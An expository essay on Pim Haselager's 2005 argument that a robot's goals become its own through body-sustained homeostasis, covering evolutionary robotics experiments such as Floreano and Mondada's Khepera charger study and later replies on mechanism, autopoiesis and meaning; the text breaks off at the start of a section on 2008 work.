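# Pim Haselager on robot autonomy and what would make a robot's goals its own

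## Two meanings of autonomy in robotics and philosophy before 2005

Pim Haselager is a philosopher and cognitive scientist at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. In "Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy", a 2005 article in *Pragmatics & Cognition*, he argued that roboticists and philosophers mean different things by autonomy. He proposed that both could work on the question of what makes a goal belong to the system that pursues it.

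Roboticists and philosophers mean different things by "autonomy". Technical autonomy, the roboticist's concept, is the ability to perform tasks in an unpredictable environment without human intervention. Philosophical autonomy is self-government, which includes choosing one's own goals. Suppose an engineer switches on a wheeled robot in a cluttered office and walks away, and the robot drives around for an hour without hitting anything. The engineer calls it autonomous, but many philosophers would say that it has no autonomy at all, since it had no part in deciding what to do there.

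### How the technical sense arose

Haselager traced the technical sense to the history of robotics, where "autonomous" came to mean that a machine performs its tasks independently. At each stage, designers stopped deciding something they had decided before.

In the oldest approach, a robot's controller (the program that turns sensor readings into movements) contained an internal model of the world, a stored description of objects, their positions and the effects of possible actions. The program updated the model from the sensors, searched it for a series of actions that would reach the goal, and sent those actions to the motors. The designer did not have to specify the order of actions in advance, such as going left around the table and then through the door, but still supplied the goal, the list of possible actions and the categories the model used to describe the room.

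Froese and Ziemke (2009) recount in *Enactive artificial intelligence* that these systems did well in simplified "toy worlds" and badly outside them. One difficulty was the frame problem. A real situation has a practically endless context, and a program that has just pushed a box needs some way to tell which of its thousands of stored facts to recheck. The world also changed while the program was planning, so its model was always going out of date.

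In the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks stopped using a central model of the world. He advised using the world as its own best model, so that a robot that needs to know where the table is can look. Behaviour-based robots, as these machines came to be called, run many simple loops from sensors to motors at the same time. Brooks arranged the loops in layers, each of which senses and acts to do one job, and the scheme is called "subsumption architecture". In *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, a 1990s survey of definitions, Franklin and Graesser mention Brooks's robot Herbert as an example and describe Sumpy, a program that works on the same principle inside a computer's file system. One layer of Sumpy moves around the file system, another compresses files, another makes backups, and another idles the program when the machine is busy. No layer contains a plan for the whole. The designer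 no longer has to describe the world to the system or work out a master plan, but still writes every layer and decides what it is for.

The engineering use of "autonomous" developed around these machines. Brooks used the word for untethered robots, which carry their own power and computing on board, according to *Autonomy*, a review of how researchers use the term (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007). In 1996, Rolf Pfeifer, a roboticist in Zurich, stated as his first design principle that autonomous agents must be able to function "without human intervention, supervision, or instruction".

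Evolutionary robotics went further by producing controllers, and sometimes bodies, through repeated variation and selection instead of direct design. A dog breeder who wants faster dogs does something similar, choosing the fastest animals of each litter as parents without needing to know how muscle works. The experimenter starts with a population of random controllers, runs each one on a robot or in a simulation, and gives it a score. The best scorers go into the next generation with small random changes, and the cycle repeats. To get a robot that avoids obstacles, the experimenter might reward speed and subtract points for coming close to a wall. Meyer, Husbands and Harvey (2008), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, list wall-following, light-seeking and arena cleaning among the behaviours researchers obtained this way, on wheeled and legged robots.

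Here the designer no longer specifies the inner workings of the controller. Froese and Ziemke point out that the engineer doesn't have to establish which correlations between sensing and moving matter in the robot's situation, because selection finds them. In *New Robotics*, published the same year as Haselager's article, Pfeifer, Iida and Bongard treat this as a matter of degree. The less directly the designer's decisions determine a behaviour, the more "emergent" they call it. They describe evolution as a "blind" but extremely powerful designer, and they wanted it to shape the robot's body as well as its program.

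Co-evolution reduces the designer's control a little more. Nolfi and Floreano studied competing populations of robots in which each population's score depends on how the other performs, and they looked for the conditions under which this leads to an "arms race". The experimenter no longer fixes the difficulty of the task, which rises as the opponents improve, but still decides what counts as winning. So by 2005 designers had stopped specifying the plan, the world model and the wiring of the controller, but they still set the goal.

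### The working definition of 2005

From the definitions in circulation within AI, Haselager put together one of his own, on page 518 of his article. *Autonomy* (2007), a post on the blog Institutional Robotics, quotes it. An autonomous agent, on this definition, keeps operating in all reasonable conditions, does so without turning to an outside designer, operator or controller, and meanwhile copes with unpredictable events in its environment or niche. ("Agent" here covers robots and programs alike.)

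The condition about outsiders is the most important part of the definition. It excludes machines steered by remote control, which looser usage had included. Froese and colleagues cite a 1995 book under whose terms even a remotely controlled Mars explorer could count as an autonomous agent. The definition lists the designer alongside the operator, which can mislead, because a designer may have settled every detail of the robot before switching it on. The robot only has to run without further help from the designer. The condition therefore concerns the period of operation and leaves open where the robot's program and goals came from. It also allows for degrees, since a robot may need help once a minute or once a month. Pfeifer and colleagues likewise treat autonomy as relative, describing it as a degree of independence from other agents.

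The phrase "all reasonable conditions" allows for the fact that every machine fails somewhere. Franklin and Graesser say that a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in an environment without light, because a system is an agent only relative to some environment. The same goes for animals, which is presumably why Haselager's wording includes the biological term "niche". Somebody has to judge which conditions are reasonable, though, and with a robot that judgement will normally follow its builders' purpose. A flooded kitchen, for example, is a fair test of a rescue robot but not of a robot vacuum cleaner.

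The requirement about unpredictable events separates autonomy from automation. Goodrich and co-authors illustrate this with a toaster, which carries out a fixed pattern of action without human help and heats every type of bread for the same time, whether or not the toast comes out right. It meets the requirement of working without an operator but not the one about unpredictable events. The same is true of a factory arm that repeats one movement in a space from which engineers have removed everything unpredictable.

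Even the full definition is modest. Froese and colleagues complain that many artificial agents, and all organisms, meet requirements of this kind almost trivially. It also doesn't mention goals. Other researchers of the period did include goals in their definitions, and some openly acknowledged that designers set them. Pattie Maes of MIT, for example, wrote of agents that realise "a set of goals or tasks for which they are designed".

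### Choosing one's own goals

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and in moral philosophy it applies primarily to persons. Hakli and Mäkelä's 2016 conference paper *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* compares the philosophical usage with the engineering one. It cites Gerald Dworkin, for whom autonomy is a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and preferences, and then either to identify with them or to change them in light of higher-order values. A smoker who craves a cigarette, wishes she did not, and sets about quitting is exercising this capacity. The paper also cites Joel Feinberg, who separated four meanings of the word as applied to individuals: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, an ideal of character, and the sovereign authority to govern oneself. The dispute about robots mostly concerns the first of these meanings.

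Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who adopts the beliefs and values of his tyrannical father and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of bloodshed he grows uneasy, goes through a crisis, gives up nearly everything he had believed in and becomes a peace activist. The story is quite plausible for a human being. They then ask readers to imagine a robot that used to work in a factory, got bored with it and now does mathematics. The son's first values came from somebody else, just as a robot's goals do, so philosophers can't be objecting only to an outside origin. On Dworkin's account, the difference is that the son could reexamine what his father had given him and reject it.

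The Institutional Robotics post reports a complaint from Haselager's article that a truly autonomous agent must be able to act on its own goals and choices, whereas robots get their goals solely from programmers and designers. Cruise control is a simple example. As *The Things We Do* describes it, the driver brings the car to the desired speed, say 65 miles per hour, and presses a button to make that speed the system's goal. The system then adjusts the fuel on hills and in headwinds without the driver's help. It has a small measure of technical autonomy because it handles some unpredictable events on its own, but it had no part in choosing the speed. Froese and Ziemke make the same point about the thermostat, whose "agenda" comes from its human designer, and they regard any talk of the thermostat's concerns as metaphor.

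An evolved robot only partly escapes the complaint. Although nobody wrote its controller, a person wrote the scoring rule used to select it. Some roboticists wanted robots to have more autonomy than this. Froese and colleagues quote a 2000 textbook by Nolfi and Floreano, which says that autonomous systems survive partly by "devising their own goals". The same textbook concedes that an agent is hardly autonomous if the experimenter largely dictates its behaviour. So roboticists and philosophers were not perfectly divided over the meaning of autonomy, although Froese and colleagues advise reading such talk of goals in robotics as loose metaphor.

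### The mechanicist reply

Mechanicism is the view that mechanisms can fully explain behaviour and cognition. Its traditional model is the clock, whose springs and gears account for every movement of the hands. Purposes seem hard to fit into this model. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* attributes the difficulty to time, since a mechanical process has its cause in the past, while a goal is a future state that does not yet exist. Control devices remove much of this difficulty. The "future" temperature that a thermostat brings about is also a present setting on its dial, which the device compares with the current reading. A mechanicist can therefore accept that systems have goals and still deny that any system chooses them freely.

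If mechanisms explain everything people do, they also explain which goals people adopt. A person's ambitions are then as much a product of genes, upbringing and the state of the brain as a robot's task is a product of its program. According to the post's account of Haselager's article, philosophers with this outlook regard free will as an illusion and hold that even adult human beings have no real choices. The complaint that robots don't freely choose their goals would then apply to people too.

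The force of this reply depends on what "choosing" means. The reply is serious if a free choice is one that no earlier cause has settled. It has much less force against Dworkin. Reflecting on one's desires and revising them may well be a mechanical process from start to finish, but the mercenary still went through it and cruise control never does. Compatibilists, who hold that a choice can be both free and fully caused, would accept the mechanicist's premise and reject the conclusion. *Mechanicism and Autonomy* (2007), a contribution to the 2007 special issue that Haselager co-edited, argues along related lines that mechanism and autonomy only appear antagonistic to people who conflate autonomy with agency. The reply is also of little use to a roboticist who wants to show that robots are autonomous, because it denies autonomy to robots and people alike.

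Roboticists can ignore the dispute because nothing they build depends on its outcome, which is why the two camps talk past each other. An engineer who makes a robot run for a month without help, on rougher ground than before, has increased its technical autonomy but given the philosopher no reason to change position, and a proof that robots cannot choose their goals would give the engineer nothing to fix. Franklin and Graesser describe an agent whose only drive is to act as George tells it to, so it consults George and then obeys. They classify it as autonomous, though on the fuzzy boundary of the concept, because both the consulting and the obeying serve the agent's own drive. A philosopher of Dworkin's kind would consider it close to a perfect example of lacking autonomy, since it does whatever George says and cannot question the arrangement, and further observation of the agent would not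 settle the disagreement.

Haselager concluded that this difference in interpretation rules out a straightforward debate about the autonomy of artificial and organic creatures. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) recommend keeping the two meanings strictly apart. In their view, "autonomy" is a descriptive term in technical practice and a normative one in human life, and people who confuse the two infer from how a machine operates that it might be responsible for something. Separate vocabularies would prevent that inference, but they would leave roboticists and philosophers with nothing to discuss. Haselager wanted the two fields to share a subject, and he looked for one in the role of the body.

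### Two ideas from biology

Homeostasis is the maintenance of vital internal conditions, such as energy or temperature, within the range a system needs to continue. For example, a person shivers when cold and sweats when hot, and both responses bring body temperature back towards 37 degrees Celsius. A thermostat similarly corrects a room's temperature when it leaves a target range, but the thermostat may go on working in a freezing house, while a person whose body temperature drifts too far dies.

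The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis in the 1970s for the way a living system continuously produces its own parts and boundary. Baxter (2008) explains on a personal blog that a multicellular organism creates the individual cells that in turn form the organism. For example, the body heals a grazed knee by growing new skin from its own cells, and that skin is part of the boundary that keeps the body going. A car, by contrast, needs someone else to repair a scratched door.

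Maturana and Varela described an autopoietic system as a homeostatic system that keeps its own organisation constant. Varela held that a system either is autopoietic or is not. In a 1974 paper, he, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe concluded that machines are non-autonomous by constitution, because their existence as units does not depend on their own operation. Froese and colleagues extend this conclusion to all the robots of their day. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low does keep an internal condition within range, in a rudimentary way, but it did not make the battery, and somebody else will have to replace the battery when it wears out. Homeostasis is a weaker requirement than autopoiesis, and one that an engineer can begin to meet. Haselager started from homeostasis when he asked what makes a goal a system's own.

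## The 2005 argument that a body makes goals a robot's own

Haselager dropped the requirement that an autonomous system choose its goals. He asked instead what makes a goal the system's own, and not just a task that somebody gave it. Engineers can study goal ownership in machines without first settling whether anyone has free will.

### Three steps from body to goal

As *Autonomy*, the Institutional Robotics post, reports it, the argument has three steps:

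1. A system can own a goal that it did not choose.
2. A goal is the system's own if it matters to the system's success or failure.
3. A goal matters in this way when it arises from the effort of body and controller together to maintain homeostasis.

Haselager concludes on page 523 of his article that a robot's goals are its own when they come from an "ongoing attempt, sustained by both the body and the control system", to maintain homeostasis. A robot that regulates its energy level is thus in some way pursuing a goal of its own, even though it is not free to ignore that goal.

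A goal can belong to someone who didn't choose it. A baby doesn't choose to want milk and can't decide to stop wanting it, yet the goal is plainly the baby's and not the parents'. If ownership required choice, most of what animals do would serve goals that belong to nobody. A follower of Gerald Dworkin might object that a smoker's craving is hers only in a weak sense if she wishes she didn't have it. That is a fair point about self-government, which Haselager treated as a separate problem from ownership.

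The claim about success and failure explains why a robot's tasks usually seem to belong to somebody else. Losing a game does nothing to a chess program, which plays the next one just as well. A delivery robot that loses a parcel causes trouble for the sender but is unaffected itself. An animal that fails to find food gets weaker and eventually dies if it keeps failing. But the claim by itself would also count some goals that aren't the robot's own. Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner will scrap it if it leaves dust on the carpet. Clean carpets then matter to the machine's survival about as much as a charged battery does, but cleaning is still the owner's goal.

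The homeostasis step addresses the vacuum cleaner example. Leaving dust behind gets the machine scrapped only if its owner decides to scrap it, whereas an empty battery stops its motors directly. This step is the most important in the argument because it replaces "mattering", which is hard to observe, with a process that an engineer can build and measure, but it is also the easiest step to doubt.

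Homeostasis can't be the only thing that makes a goal one's own. A hunger striker pursues a goal that works directly against homeostasis, yet hardly any goal could be more her own. Haselager writes "when", which need not mean "only when", and his argument is more plausible if it describes one of several ways to own a goal. But then it can't show that a system without homeostasis owns no goals.

The word "attempt" causes a different problem, since an attempt already has an aim. If reaching the charger is the robot's own goal because it serves a more basic goal of staying charged, one can ask what makes that basic goal the robot's own. Haselager could avoid this regress by using "attempt" loosely, for any machinery that pushes a variable back into range, but many simple devices contain such machinery.

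### The thermostat objection

A thermostat keeps a room's temperature within a range, but few people would say it has a goal of its own. Whether it is a counterexample depends on what "homeostasis" means. Bich and Menatti (2025), in *Homeostasis and Health*, trace the idea to Claude Bernard, who wrote in 1878 of mechanisms that keep an organism's "internal environment" constant. Walter Cannon introduced the word in the 1920s for the processes by which organisms keep some internal features within a range of viability, such as the temperature, pressure and ion concentrations of their body fluids. Cyberneticists later narrowed the concept to feedback towards a fixed setting, and a thermostat has homeostasis in that sense.

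A thermostat does not have homeostasis in Cannon's sense, because the temperature of the living room is not internal to it. *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* makes this condition explicit. Its definition of behavioural autonomy is close to Haselager's and involves the homeostatic maintenance of "essential variables under viability constraints". A variable is essential if the system can't survive when that variable drifts too far, and room temperature is not essential to a thermostat.

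A mobile phone is a harder case. Many phones dim the screen when the charge falls to 20 per cent and slow the processor when it gets too hot. Charge and temperature are internal conditions that hardware and software regulate together, and the phone stops working if either goes too far out of range. Read literally, Haselager's condition implies that the goal of saving the battery is the phone's own.

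It is better to accept this point, and conclude that owning a goal at this level is a very small achievement, than to treat it as a refutation. That conclusion fits the cautious "in some way" of the energy example and Haselager's view that designers can increase a robot's autonomy by degrees. Still, the manufacturer's engineers picked the 20 per cent for the customer's benefit, whereas in evolutionary robotics nobody has to pick such a number.

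### Two robots with the same battery

According to *Autonomy*, Haselager held that evolutionary robotics further increases a robot's autonomy because the programmer can step back from designing its behaviour. An imaginary example with invented numbers shows what this adds.

Two robots have identical bodies, with batteries that hold 100 units of charge and lose 2 units a minute. Both work 10 minutes' drive from the charger, so the journey back uses 20 units. Robot A follows an engineer's rule to drive to the charger when its charge falls to 30 units. Robot B has a neural network that evolved over several hundred generations. In each generation, controllers that let the battery run flat away from the charger stopped scoring points and left few copies. Robot B also turns back at 30 units. Both robots start back 35 minutes after leaving the charger and arrive at 45 minutes with 10 units left,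 so an observer could not tell them apart.

Both robots keep an internal condition within range, and both stop if they fail. Judged by the "ongoing attempt" alone, they own the goal of recharging equally. They differ in where the number 30 came from. A's engineer knew the drain rate and the distance, calculated how much charge the journey would use and added a margin, so the danger of a flat battery affected A's rule only through the engineer's foresight. Among B's ancestors, controllers that turned back at 15 stalled on the way, and controllers that turned back at 70 spent most of their time driving. B's threshold was set by actual failures, without anyone needing to know the drain rate.

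If both batteries age and start losing 4 units a minute, the journey back uses 40 units. Both robots still turn back at 30, so both stall two and a half minutes short of the charger. B's history makes it no better able to save itself than A. B has an advantage only if the experimenter keeps breeding controllers, because later generations can then evolve a higher threshold without anyone calculating it. Floreano, in *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, reports that populations of controllers that had evolved to find a charger readapted very rapidly after important changes to their environment. This adaptation happens in the population over generations, so it doesn't help a robot that has already stalled.

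Whether B's goal is more its own than A's depends on the phrase "arise out of" in Haselager's condition. If the phrase refers to the goal's history, B has the better claim, because its goal came from the needs of bodies like its own, while A's came from an engineer. If it refers to what keeps the goal in place now, the two robots have equal claims. The word "ongoing" favours the second reading. On that reading, evolution makes a line of robots more independent of its designers, which is worth having, but it does not make recharging matter more to the individual robot.

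### The Khepera robot and its charger

Robots had already evolved to return to a charger about a decade before Haselager's article. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996), Floreano and Mondada used the Khepera, a round two-wheeled robot that was 55 millimetres across and weighed 70 grams. They put it in an arena of 40 by 45 centimetres in a dark room. A small tower of lamps stood in one corner, and the floor beneath it was black. The robot had a simulated battery that lasted about 20 seconds, or 50 steps of the controller, and the computer reset it to full whenever the robot crossed the black area.

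At each step the robot earned a score of *V*(1 − *i*), where *V* is the average speed of the wheels and *i* is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot moving at 0.8 with a strongest reading of 0.1 earned 0.72 for that step. The formula rewards speed and distance from walls. It has no term for the charger, the light or the battery, and a robot could score reasonably well by spinning in the middle of the arena.

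Recharging raised a robot's score indirectly, by letting it run for longer. A trial ended when the battery ran out, or after 150 steps at most, and the computer divided the total score by 150 however long the robot had lasted. A robot that never recharged could therefore get no more than a third of the theoretical maximum. Staying on the charger didn't raise the score, because steps on the black area earned nothing.

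Floreano and Mondada ran a population of 100 controllers for 240 generations, which took ten days. The best controller of the last generation kept the robot moving at nearly full speed and brought it back to the charger when about a tenth of the charge remained, less than two seconds before the battery would have run out. The robot then turned and left almost at once. With a full battery it avoided the black area, and with a nearly empty one it drove straight there from each of four test positions. One unit in the network had low activity for most of the run, then became steadily more active from the time the charge was critical until the robot reached the charger. With the lamps off, the robot spent its last 18 steps circling in the middle of the arena, which the experimenters took to be a search for the light.

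A new run from different starting values reached comparable performance in 150 generations, but when the arena had obstacles from the beginning, the robots did not learn to recharge regularly. Floreano and Mondada then tried adding the obstacles after the robots had learned to find the charger. They continued for almost 1,000 hours, but even the best controllers succeeded from very few starting positions.

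Floreano and Mondada describe finding the charger and returning to it on time as sub-goals "created by the agent itself". This is close to what Haselager needed, since nobody specified the behaviour and it depended on an internal condition. However, the battery was simulated, and the robot drew its actual power through a cable. They simulated the battery because the real one ran for 40 minutes and took 30 to recharge, so the same experiment would have lasted about six years. As a result, the robot's body was never at risk. When one of the roughly 24,000 controllers "died", the computer loaded the next into the same robot. Each controller did regulate a variable on which its own reproduction depended, but this meets only half of Haselager's standard, because the body played no part in keeping that regulation going.

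### The experimenter still chooses what is selected

Floreano and Mondada set up the experiment so that recharging would benefit the robot, though they did not tell it to recharge. They painted the floor, put the lamps above it and gave the network a sensor for battery level. They also decided that an empty battery would end the trial and so count as the robot's death, even though the robot was still running.

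Floreano and Mondada were aware of part of the problem. They preferred a general criterion of survival to a detailed scoring formula that dictates the behaviour, admitted that they had kept a vague measure of performance, and suggested repeating the experiment with no formula, copying the controllers that lasted longest. In *Evolution of Embodied Intelligence*, Floreano, Mondada and colleagues retell a thought experiment by the neurophysiologist Valentino Braitenberg. Simple robots drive around on a table. A person keeps picking one up, building a slightly faulty copy and putting both back. Robots that fall off leave no more copies, so later ones get better at staying on, though nobody has scored them. But a person still builds the copies and chose a table with an edge.

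Outside selection may not matter, though. People bred greyhounds for speed, but a greyhound's hunger is still its own, because a dog that doesn't eat starves, whatever the breeders had in mind. This seems a good answer to the objection as it applies to dogs, but it depends on breeders having started with animals that already had needs. The comparison fails for a robot whose only stake in recharging is a score the experimenter hands out. The objection is therefore much stronger against the simulated battery than it would be against a robot that really stopped when its power ran out.

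### Evolving the body as well

The Khepera's body stayed the same throughout, so only the controllers could adapt. Floreano and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on obstacle avoidance in which they adapted to the body. The robot could drive equally well in either direction, but six of its eight sensors were on one side. Controllers that drove with the other side in front got stuck in corners and died out. Engineers had chosen the number of sensors, the wheels and the need for electricity, which determined the conditions a controller had to keep within range. If goals come from the body, a designer who fixes the body also fixes many of the goals.

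This gives Haselager a reason to suggest that body and control system should evolve together. Other roboticists wanted the same thing for practical reasons. Pfeifer (2004) argued that a robot's shape, materials and control must be in balance with one another and with the environment. He considered artificial evolution combined with morphogenesis, the growth of a body's form, a necessary tool for designing such robots. A team at the University of Sussex had taken a small step in this direction in the 1990s, with a camera that hung from a frame and moved around a box. As Floreano and colleagues recount, the team evolved the camera's neural network together with the size and position of the groups of pixels that fed it, so part of the "eye" evolved along with the controller. The evolved systems needed only two groups of pixels to tell a rectangle from a triangle. As they swept the camera sideways,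 a triangle activated both groups at once, while a rectangle activated the upper one first. But the task was to approach a shape on a wall, and the system had no internal condition to maintain.

Roboticists also use "co-evolution" in another sense, to mean the evolution of competing populations. Nolfi and Floreano, in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, evolved 100 predators and 100 prey for 100 generations, mostly in simulation. The predator could see the prey within an angle of 36 degrees, and the prey could move twice as fast as the predator. The predator scored one point for a catch, and the prey scored one for escaping. The basic version of the experiment produced no steady arms race. The populations lost and rediscovered the same strategies, and later robots did not reliably beat much earlier opponents.

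In a version with physical robots, according to Floreano and colleagues, predators were chasing the prey after 20 generations. About 25 generations later, they watched from a distance and cut the prey off. After another 25, they waited beside a wall for the prey, which approached too fast to detect them in time. Nobody had specified these tactics, but the engineers had fixed the design of both bodies in advance, and the prey lost a point when caught but was not damaged. This kind of competition does not give either robot a homeostatic need.

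The 2005 argument concerns the co-evolution of a robot's body and controller. Haselager had already used the term "co-evolutionary robotics" in the title of a 2004 paper for a Brazilian conference on neural networks, "Co-evolutionary robotics and the problems of autonomy". But the term can also refer to competing populations that evolve together, as it does in *Progress is not optimization*, a thesis that tried to reproduce Nolfi and Floreano's results with such populations and could not fully match them. The 2004 title is therefore not evidence that Haselager already had the evolution of bodies in mind.

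### From homeostasis to autopoiesis

A robot whose body and controller had evolved together would still depend on people to build and repair it, so Haselager suggested adding autopoiesis, or self-production, to homeostasis.

The addition would help with the regress that began with the word "attempt". A robot can be complete and switched off before anyone gives it the goal of staying charged. An autopoietic system exists only as long as it produces itself, so nobody could have the system first and give it the goal of keeping going later.

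Requiring autopoiesis for ownership makes the standard far harder to meet. A robot that manages its own energy would own none of its goals, and neither would any other robot of the time. If autopoiesis is only an improvement, that robot already owns one modest goal and could come to own its goals more fully. In 2005 Haselager took this milder position and left open whether full autonomy was attainable. In *The meaningful body*, Haselager and Gonzalez (2006) named autopoiesis as one of four characteristics of organic bodies. Without these characteristics, they argued, signs were unlikely to mean anything to an artificial system.

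## Haselager and Gonzalez on bodies and mechanism, and the replies, 2002 to 2009

"The meaningful body" came out of a collaboration between Haselager and Maria Eunice Quilici Gonzalez begun several years earlier. Gonzalez worked in the philosophy programme of São Paulo State University in Marília, Brazil, where Haselager was also affiliated. Their joint work deals with self-organization and with what an organic body has that a manufactured one lacks.

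### Circular causality

In *Causalidade circular e causação mental*, Haselager and Gonzalez (2002) took up a dispute about how thoughts cause behaviour. Suppose Ana believes there is milk in the fridge and walks to the kitchen. According to externalists, what her belief is about depends partly on things outside her head, such as the milk. But the nerve signals that move her legs are all inside her body, so it is unclear how the content of her belief could affect what she does. Some philosophers conclude that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, has failed. Others, most notably Jaegwon Kim, side with physicalism. Haselager and Gonzalez offered circular causality as a possible way out, though they phrased this as a question in their title.

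In self-organization, a pattern arises from the interactions of the parts, without a leader or a plan. After a good concert, for example, the audience sometimes falls into a common rhythm as each person claps a little faster or slower to match the people nearby. The causality is circular because the clappers produce the rhythm, which then affects when each of them claps.

One can describe Ana's walk in a similar way. Her nerves move her legs, her movements change what she sees, and what she sees changes the activity of her nerves, so the kitchen is part of the loop. This description fits the milk less well, because she can't see it behind a closed door. A follower of Kim can reply that a loop is nothing more than its parts. Each clapper responds to particular sounds from particular neighbours, and if those sounds fully account for the next clap, there is nothing left for the rhythm to cause.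 This is a strong reply to anyone who treats the rhythm as an extra force, but a weaker one against the modest claim that the rhythm helps explain why people at opposite ends of the hall clap at the same moment.

In 2004 Gonzalez, Haselager and their colleague Mariana Broens connected self-organization with agency, the capacity to act, in "Consciousness and agency: The importance of self-organized action". Self-organization may help explain what makes a goal a system's own, because nobody outside the system has to impose the pattern. No one sets the tempo when an audience claps in rhythm, for example, whereas an engineer or a householder sets a thermostat. But self-organization can't be the whole explanation, because the applause has no goals of its own, and nothing acts to prolong the rhythm when the audience tires.

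### Why signs might mean nothing to a robot

In "The meaningful body", Haselager and Gonzalez asked how a sign such as smoke could mean anything to a robot itself. A robot with a smoke detector can drive away from smoke, just as a deer runs away when it smells smoke, and an observer may find the two responses equally sensible.

Hooijmans and Keijzer (2007), in *Robotics, biological grounding and the Fregean tradition*, trace this question back to John Searle's Chinese room of 1980, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for answering Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. The answers are good, but the person understands none of them. In 1990 Stevan Harnad concluded that the symbols in a computer program are like the words in a book, which have meaning only for readers. He proposed connecting the symbols to the world through sensors.

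Haselager and Gonzalez thought that remedy was not enough, because robots sense the world and act in it but still seemed to lack any sensitivity to the significance of signs. They granted that one might expect meaning to emerge this way, especially in reactive and evolved robots, and they blamed the robots' artificial bodies for the apparent failure. They suggested calling robots "physicalized" rather than embodied, because their materials have more in common with cars and aeroplanes than with organisms.

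On their account, meaning is closely related to the strengths and weaknesses of an organic body in its struggle for survival. They list four characteristics of such bodies: autopoiesis, metabolism, self-organization and centrifugal development. The last comes from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, whom Froese and Ziemke quote. A watchmaker makes the hands, springs and cogs and then assembles them, whereas a newt starts as a single cell and grows its organs outwards.

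The four probably don't matter equally. A perfect copy of a deer, assembled atom by atom in a laboratory, would be built from parts like a watch. But it would get hungry and run from smoke, and it is hard to believe that smoke would mean nothing to it, so centrifugal development seems to be the usual way of getting the right kind of body, not a separate requirement. Self-organization is too common to be decisive, as the applause shows. The argument therefore rests mostly on metabolism and autopoiesis. They also explain why the fact that fire would destroy a robot isn't enough to make fire matter to it. A deer has to work constantly to maintain its body, and fire threatens that work, while a robot's body lasts without any effort on its part.

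The chapter is hard to reconcile with the 2005 article, in which a robot that manages its own energy is in some way pursuing its own goal. If recharging is the robot's own goal, it is odd to say that a lamp above the charger, which to the robot is a sign of energy, means nothing to it. Haselager and Gonzalez wrote that without the four characteristics there would be "little possibility" of meaningful signs, which is weaker than saying there would be none. Haselager could hold both views if ownership and meaning come in degrees and the robot has about equally little of each.

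### Can a mechanism be autonomous?

In 2007 Gonzalez, Haselager and the cognitive scientist Itiel Dror edited *Mechanicism and Autonomy*, a special issue of *Pragmatics & Cognition* on what robotics can teach us about human cognition and action. It is hard to see how a system could govern itself if mechanisms explain everything it does, and the contributors gave different answers to this problem.

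Ioan Muntean and Cory Wright saw no real conflict. They separated autonomy from agency and suggested that autonomy could emerge from complex forms of control, especially homeostatic regulation. A sleeping person may illustrate the separation, since her body keeps its temperature steady although she isn't acting. This is close to Haselager's position, but Muntean and Wright thought allostasis was a better model for making artificial systems more autonomous. Homeostatic regulation corrects a condition after it has drifted, while allostatic regulation adjusts in anticipation of a need, as when a runner's heart speeds up before a race.

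The two imaginary robots with ageing batteries stalled because they still turned back at 30 units of charge when the return journey used 40. An allostatic robot would detect the faster drain, raise its threshold to, say, 45, and arrive with 5 units left. It is less clear whether this makes recharging more the robot's own goal, since a robot that predicts an empty battery has no more to lose from it than a robot that only reacts.

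Mark Bickhard called his contribution "Mechanism is not enough". In an earlier paper, which Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo cite in *Autonomy*, he defined an autonomous system as one that actively contributes to its own persistence, and he allowed for different kinds and degrees of contribution. A candle flame contributes a little by melting the wax that feeds it, and a bacterium contributes more by swimming towards sugar. By this measure, a robot that drives to its charger helps keep itself running but does nothing to maintain its wheels and wiring.

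Claus Emmeche regarded robots as only "quasi-autonomous". Drawing on biosemiotics, the study of signs in living systems, he argued that robots presuppose human beings who live in societies and use technology. That is true, but dependence on other people can't by itself be the problem. A patient on dialysis depends on engineers, nurses and a power supply, and her thirst is still her own. The engineers didn't give her the need to drink, whereas a robot's makers usually supply both the need and the means of meeting it.

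Hooijmans and Keijzer doubted that anyone could tell whether a robot was enough like an organism. They considered a robot that finds its way to a recharging station and asked how well it models a hungry animal in search of food. People notice the resemblance immediately, but in doing so they overlook huge differences in physical make-up, evolutionary background and complexity of movement. Hooijmans and Keijzer called this the biological grounding problem. They adapted a list by Noel Sharkey and Tom Ziemke of ways to give a robot a connection with the world that doesn't depend on its makers' interpretation:

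| Kind of grounding | What the system has | What still comes from people |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Sensors that feed its internal symbols | Categories that may only imitate the engineers' own |
| Robotic | Sensors and motors attached to a central program | The program and the behaviour |
| Organismoid | Direct links between sensing and moving, as in Brooks's robots | The choice of what the behaviour is for |
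| By learning | The ability to adjust its own parameters | The control structure |
| Evolutionary | An evolved control structure | The scoring rule and the manufactured body |
| Organismic | A living body that produces itself | Neither its structure nor its upkeep |

A further version, which they name after Uexküll, adds the requirement that the organism has experiences. At every level short of a living organism, one can still ask whether the system is an agent or only looks like one to people, and Hooijmans and Keijzer found no clear criterion for where to stop. They recommended that researchers instead begin with simple organisms, such as nematode worms and bacteria, and find out how cognition arises there. Whether anything other than living things could have cognition would become a side issue. They cite the philosopher Andy Clark as an opponent. He treats cognition as information processing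 that can spread beyond the body, and has called the insistence on biology "biochauvinism".

One can read Haselager's appeal to homeostasis as a proposal to stop between the evolutionary and organismic levels. He had reason to stop there, because regulation seems to explain how success and failure could matter to a system. But the appeal to regulation helps only if the robot's regulation resembles an animal's in the relevant respect, and Hooijmans and Keijzer thought people were bad at judging whether it does.

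### Producing one's own identity

In 2008 Haselager and Gonzalez published a chapter in Portuguese, "Auto-organização e autonomia" ("Self-organization and autonomy"), in a collection that Gonzalez co-edited. By then, researchers who followed Maturana and Varela had proposed a stricter test for autonomy.

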